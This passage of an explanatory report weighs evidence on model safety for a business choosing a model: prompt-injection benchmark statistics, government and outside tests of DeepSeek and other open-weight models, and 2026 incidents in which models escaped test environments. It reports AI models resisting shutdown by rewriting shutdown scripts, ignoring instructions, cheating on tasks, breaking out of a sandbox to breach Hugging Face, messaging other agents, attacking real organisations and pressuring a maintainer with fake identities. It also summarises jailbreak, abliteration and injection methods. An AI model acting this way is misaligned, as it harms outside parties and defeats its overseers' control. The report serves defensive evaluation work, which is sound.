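The last column uses the same calculation as the example of the hundred malicious emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For Opus 5, this gives 1 − 0.996¹⁵ = 5.8%, one percentage point more than the 4.8% that Gray Swan measured.

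Rounding can't explain that gap. For Opus 5 to reach 3.6% after 10 attempts, it must have failed on at least 0.37% of single attempts, which would give about 5.4% after 15. Rounding does explain the gap for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan recorded five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and the formula then gives the published scores of 0.7% after 10 attempts and 1.0% after 15.

Fable 5's numbers are harder to reconcile. Anthropic reports that the model's failure rate was 1.13% when the fallback model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 answered itself, yet the score for one attempt is 0.6%. The headline scores must therefore weight scenarios or attacks differently than a plain count of runs would. A builder who wants to use these numbers in its own risk estimate should ask how Gray Swan averages them.

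### Why successes bunch together

Repeated attacks on Opus 5 succeed less often than the formula predicts because, as in the Shade coding tests, some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is 0.4% per attempt, like Opus 5's. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 46% chance of having broken the weak scenario and still no chance in the others, so the average is 4.6%.

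The effect grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. So the formula is roughly right for ten emails but badly overstates the average risk for a hundred. But it would understate the risk for a shop whose agent resembles one of the weak scenarios, because that shop's p is higher than the average.

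Failures in the competition were bunched in the same way. Opus 4.5 failed about 60 times in 12,000 attempts. If those failures had been spread at random across the 37 scenarios, about seven scenarios would have had none, but 24 had none. This is partly because attackers could choose their scenarios and tended to reuse whatever had just worked. A handful of skilled participants also produced a large share of the successful attacks.

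The rest comes from the models and the settings. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Its overall score was 1.0%, so computer use must make up about a fifth of the scenarios and nearly all of the score. Dziemian and colleagues guess that coding was the safest setting in their competition because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, which may look more like the material that companies use in safety training.

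CAISI advises reading attack results task by task as well as in aggregate, and the shop should look first at tool use. Zero successful attacks there is the best result available, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If tool use made up the same share of runs as it did of the original scenarios, it accounted for about 3,100 of the 7,124 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.1% per attempt. A fraudster who sent the shop a hundred emails might have up to a 9% chance of at least one success.

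### The same model with two scores

Opus 5 scored 2.0% on this benchmark after 15 attempts when Anthropic released the model in July 2026, and 4.8% in September. Anthropic had not released a new Opus 5 in between. The July edition of the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), and the September edition added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

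Fable 5's score rose by almost the same factor, from 2.8% in July (reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) to 6.5% in September. The test most likely became harder, since both models' scores rose together. The September scores also include fallbacks, but these probably didn't raise the scores, since Fable 5 did slightly better on the requests that went to the fallback.

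On the same edition of the benchmark, Fable 5.1's risk was almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing Fable 5.1's September score of 1.0% with Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would suggest that the risk had only halved. Mixing dates can also make a model look worse. In December, Gray Swan launched a public ranking called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a prompt injection test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon led it, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These results don't show that Claude slipped from 1.0% to above 2.5%, because the attacks may have changed again.

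### How far to trust the ranking

The benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, so it can miss weaknesses that a stronger attacker would find. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tested it on a replica of Gray Swan's arena. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios that it had not seen in training, while human attackers had succeeded in a small share of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Anthropic's results show a similar difference. When Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 benchmark runs, but in nearly nine in ten of the requests it handled from the stronger Shade attacker.

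The fixed list is still useful because it tests every model on the same attacks, which adaptive attackers don't do. Anyone can copy an attack that already works, so a model that fails on stock attacks is unsafe even against people with no skill. The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI similarly describes passing its own test of safeguards as a minimum that doesn't make a model secure (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Gray Swan replaces its attacks as new competitions finish, which keeps the test current but makes scores hard to compare over time.

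Anthropic leaves out models that competition participants attacked directly, because the attacks fit those models too closely for a fair comparison with models nobody had attacked. The earlier reruns support that choice. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the 2,679 came from people who had beaten Opus 4.5 in the competition, but at least half of those worked again, so under 2% of the attacks accounted for at least a third of its failures.

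But the remedy may leave builders without a current score for older models, which many agents still use. Fable 5.1's 1.0% was also measured before attackers had studied the model. Once they do, the share of attacks that work on it should rise, as it would have for Opus 4.5. So the shop can expect a new model's score to be about as good as it will ever get.

The models in the September comparison also had different protections. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with blocking classifiers but without probes. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra protections. If they do, the underlying models differ more than the chart suggests. Such protections can change a result completely, as auto mode did in Anthropic's browser test. The benchmark's setup is a reasonable match for a company that calls Claude through the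 bare interface with thinking on. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed on 30% of the rerun attacks with thinking and 35% without.

The companies under test also helped create the benchmark. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI gave feedback on the paper. AI labs helped pay for the competition, and Gray Swan gave each lab the attacks on its own models, which the lab could use to train its next model. Anthropic also buys testing from Gray Swan. A reader could reasonably suspect that these ties partly explain Claude's lead.

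Several facts count against outright favoritism. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models drew similar numbers of attackers. Two government institutes received the full data. Google has no author on the paper, yet its models lead the December ranking. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 new tests for the tracker, yet its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last for prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. A lab could still gain a subtler advantage by training on the last competition's attacks, which may help it more in the next competition than against a fraudster who tries something new.

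### Which providers publish comparable numbers

Among the large providers, Anthropic publishes its results on the benchmark in its system cards, along with competitors' scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an open-weight provider, lists the IPI arena among its outside tests before release, next to Shade and a public bug bounty. Other companies publish different things. A June comparison by VentureBeat listed an internal connector test for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model card and a separate safety report for Google's Gemini 3 models, and no card for a closed model from Meta.

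Comparing one company's internal figure with another's outside score can mislead a builder, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker addresses the model itself. In July, its failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 20.0% within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By the formula above, that means at least 1.5% per attempt, 30 times the GPT-Red figure. The two tests use different kinds of attack, and OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the lower figure measures resistance to an attacker the model has trained against. The higher figure is the relevant one for the shop, because its fraudster hides instructions in an email.

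Builders can use Gray Swan's tracker to check models whose makers publish no injection results. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and a good score on one doesn't show how a model will do on another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the tracker's lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. A model that avoids it can still obey a malicious email, so a builder considering GPT-6.2 Astra for a refund agent needs its injection score.

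### How much the choice of model matters

Every edition of the test has found large differences between models. In the competition, attempts succeeded 17 times as often against the worst model as against the best. In December, the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 94.3% for Nemotron and, as reported in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

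A builder can't guess a model's place in this range from its general capability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science exam, and it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about equally well on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparative testing of this kind can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt.

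Large differences between models are more reliable than small ones. In July's edition, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, with an attack success rate of 2.0% against 5.9%, but Sonnet 5 did better against both Shade attackers in September's coding tests. The ranking of companies also changes with the kind of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted as well as Fable 5 when FAR.AI tried to talk models into helping with weapons and hacking, but its attack success rate in July's injection benchmark was seven times Fable 5's. Cisco researchers tested 15 models with single requests and then with longer conversations in which the attacker kept adapting. The two tests ranked the models differently, and for more than half of the models the success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

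The choice of test affects the models' scores even more than it affects their ranking. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and each model failed in most of them. Cohen and Simon Segal work for the company Alice, which does AI safety work for other companies and so has an interest in alarming results, but their scenarios may also be closer to what an office agent encounters. A 1.0% score on one benchmark therefore does not predict the rate a particular company will see.

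The ranking gives the shop a rough idea of how much money a better model could save it. Suppose that 20 fraudsters each send it 15 malicious emails, and that its agent is about as easy to attack as the average scenario. With a model at 1.0%, the shop should expect 0.2 fraudsters to succeed, so most likely none. With a model between 24% and 53%, it should expect between five and eleven. Anyone who gets one refund will ask for another, so at $400 a refund, eleven successful fraudsters would cost the shop at least $4,400.

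## An open-weight model with little published testing: DeepSeek

A shop that builds its refund agent on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, has much less to read from its provider than a shop that builds on Claude, which comes with a long system card. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the shop could run one on its own servers, and their low prices also attract builders. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders have produced most of the public evidence on how safe DeepSeek's models are, and the shop has to work out how much of it applies to the copy it will use.

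### What CAISI found in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

CAISI tested the models for agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login credentials. CAISI also tested how the models responded to harmful requests from the user. With a common jailbreak, a wording designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded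 to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking result matters more for the refund agent, but it is only a ratio. R1-0528 followed 12% of planted instructions if the American models followed 1%, and 60% if they followed 5%. A shop using R1-0528 that receives 20 malicious emails a month would lose two or three refunds in the first case and twelve in the second. The shop needs the underlying rates for each kind of attack to estimate its losses.

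### When the tester's government has a side

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's official tasks include securing American leadership in AI. Given that mandate, readers can fairly ask whether CAISI would have published a result that favored DeepSeek.

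Anyone with enough servers can check part of CAISI's work by downloading the same three DeepSeek models and running the public benchmarks among the 19. Outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks, which CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The comparison was also uneven because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Closed models such as GPT-5 run only on servers controlled by their providers or partners, which may add protections. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public, would be the fairest comparison, but NIST's headline figures don't separate it from the other US models.

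CAISI's later work gives more reason to trust its methods. For the V4 Pro evaluation in 2026, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those where DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which showed that its copy of the model was running properly. And it has published results that don't suit the political message, such as V4 Pro's lower cost.

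A tester with the opposite incentive has since found a similar weakness to jailbreaks. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Politics therefore probably affected the 2025 press release more than it affected the measurements. Concordia's results agree with the earlier ones on jailbreaks, but its five areas of risk (hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control) do not include indirect prompt injection.

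### How newer models do

The 2025 figures describe models that DeepSeek has since replaced, and most of the newer government tests measure what Chinese models can do rather than how well they resist attack. The V4 Pro evaluation covered only capability and cost. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software, science and mathematics. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking ability.

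The V4 Pro evaluation still shows how a provider's own results can depend on the benchmarks it chooses. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's, which included private tests, it was about eight months behind. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. A model may have seen public problems in training, and the same could happen with a published list of prompt injections.

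The best recent evidence on hijacking comes from a report about another company's model, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Beijing company that releases open-weight models. CAISI had each model act as an office assistant with simulated emails, calendar events and documents. It planted attacks in all three, using four realistic malicious tasks.

CAISI started with 31 public attacks. For each model, task and route, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and then measured that attack's success on a different set. Using the same scenarios for both steps would overstate the attack's success, because its lead over the others is partly luck. Picking the best attack is realistic, since fraudsters also keep using what works. CAISI then ran an automated attacker that searched for new attacks against each model, but only for one malicious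 task and one route.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also withstood more rounds of the automated attacker than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the American closed models. The other Chinese models in the comparison were DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A company that wants an open-weight model and worries mainly about prompt injection through email has a reason to consider GLM-5.2 before DeepSeek V4. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had reported no agent security results of its own.

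The cloud company Ubicloud also found DeepSeek weak against prompt injection. V4 Pro scored 59 out of 100, while Kimi K2.6, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 all scored above 99. The test was small, since its attacks came from published benchmarks, one of which Ubicloud had expanded from a single scenario to ten. The near-perfect scores are also hard to rely on, because Gray Swan's attackers broke newer relatives of the Kimi and Nemotron models within 15 attempts more than half the time. But even if the test can't distinguish between the good models, failing about four in ten stock attacks is a serious weakness.

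A model can also break rules with no attacker present. The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, not to answer with code reproduced from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model follows task restrictions before giving it more access. For the shop, that means checking whether the agent obeys a rule such as "never refund more than $50 without approval" when breaking it would close a customer's case faster.

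Two Chinese groups tested DeepSeek's newest models for comparable behavior. Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases, and in 12% with guardrails on. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported on Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun AI is a Beijing group that took no money from DeepSeek. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when instructed to allow shutdown. One line in the system prompt telling the model to allow shutdown may therefore prevent much of this behavior, so a builder should include it.

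Instructions didn't always help. In a long task, the same model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere. Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested, so they could behave worse in ordinary use.

| Test | DeepSeek model | Copy tested | What bears on a refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Downloaded weights | Hijacking, on models since replaced |
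| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | Downloaded weights | Capability and cost only |
| CAISI, July 2026 | V4, as a comparison | Downloaded weights, no added safeguards | Hijacking |
| Fangcun AI, October 2026 | V4.1 Flash-1017 | DeepSeek's public interface | Rule-breaking in long tasks |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro 0813 | Interface, with and without guardrails | Effect of guardrails on misuse |

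"V4 Pro" alone doesn't identify a model. Concordia compared V4 Pro 0813 with the earlier V4 Pro 0424 and found the later version much safer. Fangcun ran its tests from October 4 to October 25, but DeepSeek didn't release V4.1 Flash-1017 until October 17. The earlier runs may have been on the older V4 systems that Fangcun used for comparison, but a builder who relies on the 39% figure should ask Fangcun to confirm this.

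### What a failing grade means

A builder without time to read five test reports might look for a single grade. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and graded each company in each area. The overall score is the average of the six grades. DeepSeek failed, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

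| Provider | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

"Risk assessment" covers testing for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. "Current harms" covers scores on public safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment but got a C- on current harms, better than Meta's grade, so a poorly documented model can do respectably on benchmarks. xAI failed overall but did better on risk assessment than Z.ai or Alibaba. A builder who compared only the overall grades would miss these differences.

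The other three areas are safety frameworks, governance and existential safety (preparing for AI that could escape human control). They make up half of the overall score and have little to do with kettle refunds. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers indirect prompt injection.

The grades also depend on what companies disclose. The Institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not return. It acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get much the same grade as one that doesn't test. This matters less to a builder, who has no published results to rely on in either case.

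Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests, and that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A lack of publicly reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more directly. Its December 2025 edition covers, among other things, whether companies name the crawler that collects their training data from the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no such information from DeepSeek and noted that someone had asked for the name on the company's public code page and got no reply. The crawler's name won't help a shop judge its refund agent, but the lack of a reply is a small warning because the shop may one day need an answer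 about security through the same channels.

DeepSeek has become somewhat more open since the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. It commissioned Concordia's tests, and in December it published a risk-management framework, which the Institute had criticized it for not having. The framework sorts models into three tiers, separately for hacking, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). In each area, DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, but one that matches or beats it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, which is the highest tier, DeepSeek won't publish the weights without documented evidence of a safety margin.

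The lowest tier depends on what competitors have released, so its threshold rises whenever one of them publishes a more capable model, even if that model is unsafe. Prompt injection isn't among the risks covered. But DeepSeek now has to test open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its own service, which is how a shop would run them. The shop should ask for those results and the model version they apply to.

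### Why a test of the weights may not cover the copy in use

A closed provider may pass a request to an older model without telling the shop. With open weights, it can be hard to know exactly what the shop is using for a different reason, which is that any number of companies can offer the same model under the same name. CAISI warned that tests run through services hosted by Z.ai, DeepSeek or others might give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards.

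Hosts often save money by quantizing a model, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits each and half that at eight bits, so it fits on fewer chips. The rounding changes the model's outputs slightly. CAISI ran an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve customers that way, and CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics tests. That is good evidence that quantization did little harm to those abilities, but it doesn't show that the quantized model refuses the same requests or resists the same instructions injected into emails.

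Settings also affect results. When CAISI left out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, the model's scores dropped by 5–10%, although the prompt only told the model how to lay out its answer. A host can also set a different limit on reply length, use different software to turn the model's text into tool calls, or add or omit filters. In Concordia's tests, guardrails improved V4 Pro's robustness to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. A shop that moved to a cheaper host without guardrails would lose that gain.

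Many developers reach DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models and can route requests for one model to different hosts. V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model there in the week after its release. If a shop doesn't fix its choice of host, different copies of the model may handle its refunds from one day to the next.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin devised a statistical check for this problem in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester needs only replies from the host and replies from a trusted copy of the weights:

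1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several replies to each, both from the host and from the trusted copy. Around ten replies per prompt is enough for a useful test.
2. Compare the replies to each prompt in pairs and give each pair a similarity score. A simple score counts the positions at which the two texts match.
3. Average the scores for pairs within the host's replies, for pairs within the trusted copy's replies, and for mixed pairs. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
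4. Mix all the replies together, assign them at random to "host" and "trusted copy", and repeat the calculation many times. If the real result is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the two copies differ.

For example, the prompt might describe a borderline refund and allow only the replies "approve" and "decline". If the trusted copy approves 70% of the time and the host's copy 90%, two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the host match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A mixed pair matches with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The result is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if both copies approved at the same rate. Real samples are noisy, and step 4 shows how large a result chance alone would produce.

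Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of 31 faithful endpoints would fail by chance, so most of the eleven differences were probably real. The test can also miss differences, since it caught the typical alteration about 77% of the time in trials with deliberately altered models.

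Those hosts and models are two years out of date, but the method works for any open-weight model. A positive result doesn't show what the host changed or whether the change makes the agent less safe, and a negative result covers only the prompts tested. The shop should include malicious emails among its prompts, since a filter might act on those but not on ordinary complaints. It also needs a trusted copy of the model, which for a large model may mean renting expensive servers for a few hours.

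Moonshot offered a simpler check for its own model in autumn 2025. Its vendor verifier sends the same tool-using requests to Moonshot's service and to other hosts, then compares how often the model calls a tool and how many calls don't fit the tool's required format. Some hosts returned malformed calls far more often than Moonshot did. The verifier tests reliability and doesn't cover attacks, but reliability matters for a refund agent because it makes every payment through a tool call. A call with the amount in the wrong field might fail or pay the wrong sum. A shop that uses DeepSeek could run the same comparison with its own refund tool, using DeepSeek's service as the standard.

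### What happens when the builder changes the weights

A builder can also change the model on purpose. A shop might fine-tune it (train the downloaded weights further) on a few thousand of its old emails so that the agent writes in the shop's style. The published safety results come from tests of the weights before that training.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer nearly any harmful request. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though by less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found a stranger effect in the newer GPT-4o. After they trained it to write code with security flaws without telling the user, it gave hostile or deceptive answers about 20%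 of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as a security class.

The second result matters for the refund agent because old customer emails can also contain bad conduct. If the shop's staff used to invent reasons to turn down valid claims, an agent trained on their replies may learn that dishonesty along with the house style. It is unknown whether the agent would generalise from evasive emails as GPT-4o did from insecure code, and the shop can find out only by testing its own fine-tuned copy.

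Removing a model's refusals doesn't require training data. In "abliteration", a person finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, and the altered model refused less while keeping most of its abilities, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also bypassed the unaltered model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so the comparison with Claude in the same article deserves some caution. But CAISI makes the same general point about open weights. It did not test altered copies of GLM-5.2, so it treats its jailbreak results as a lower limit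 on how easily people could misuse the model.

A shop could install an abliterated or otherwise altered model for its refund agent by mistake, since anyone can upload a modified copy to a sharing site under a similar name. The shop should download the weights from the provider's official page and, before installing them, check that the files' checksums (short codes that change if a file changes) match the ones published there.

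None of these experiments measured indirect prompt injection. A fine-tuned model might still refuse to write malware but obey instructions hidden in white text in a customer's complaint, or it might ignore the hidden instructions but agree to write malware. After fine-tuning, the shop should rerun its injection tests and its checks on refund limits, and compare the results with those from the original weights.

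Downloadable weights let the shop store the exact files it tested, along with the settings and the server software, where nobody else can change them. The provider of a closed model can alter the service on any day. Test results from November will still apply to a stored copy of V4 Pro 0813 next summer, although fraudsters will have had longer to learn its weaknesses.

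## When the test itself was faulty: the evaluation incidents of summer 2026

A company can store the exact weights a tester examined and still rely on a bad result, because the test itself may be faulty. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had believed the models had no open connection to the internet.

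Most of these tests used a format called capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of secret information, the flag. Providers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do without them. The main protection for everyone outside the test environment is then its isolation.

### One supplier, three providers

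Irregular, the security company that caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions, also tests models for large AI companies before release. One of its scenarios measured whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's staff made up a company name that they believed no real company used, but they missed a little-known website with that name. The test environment also had an internet connection that should have been closed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that nearly all runs stayed inside the simulated network, but in a handful the model went to the real website and broke in.

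Anthropic found its share of the problem by looking back. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on July 23 and within a day had turned up three incidents, involving six runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data.
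- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 had compromised a real target, according to a letter to the company from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that all three providers pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular.

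Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. The two accounts agree if Irregular means only the scenario with the matching name, which takes up most of its post. A customer checking old results that asked Irregular only about that scenario could have got a reassuring answer even though its other runs had the same open connection.

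Anthropic's first search also missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

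One reason is that Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of them.

### OpenAI's escape to Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review occurred in a test that OpenAI ran itself, and it did not result from a connection left open by mistake. The models could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software and used it to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21.

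OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warnings that the company missed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents on the package server. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed that server. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages, so OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models.

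Checking the connections before the test could have caught Irregular's fault but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models created their own way out during the test. Catching that requires monitoring during the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

### A test with the internet switched on

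UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on one hacking challenge in July. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

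Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions did the same things.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs and that open internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's hacking tests.

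### What a faulty environment does to a score

A fault in the test environment can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. A model that spends hours attacking the wrong company is not looking for the flag, so the test understates its skill. UK AISI's faulty prompts probably had the same effect.

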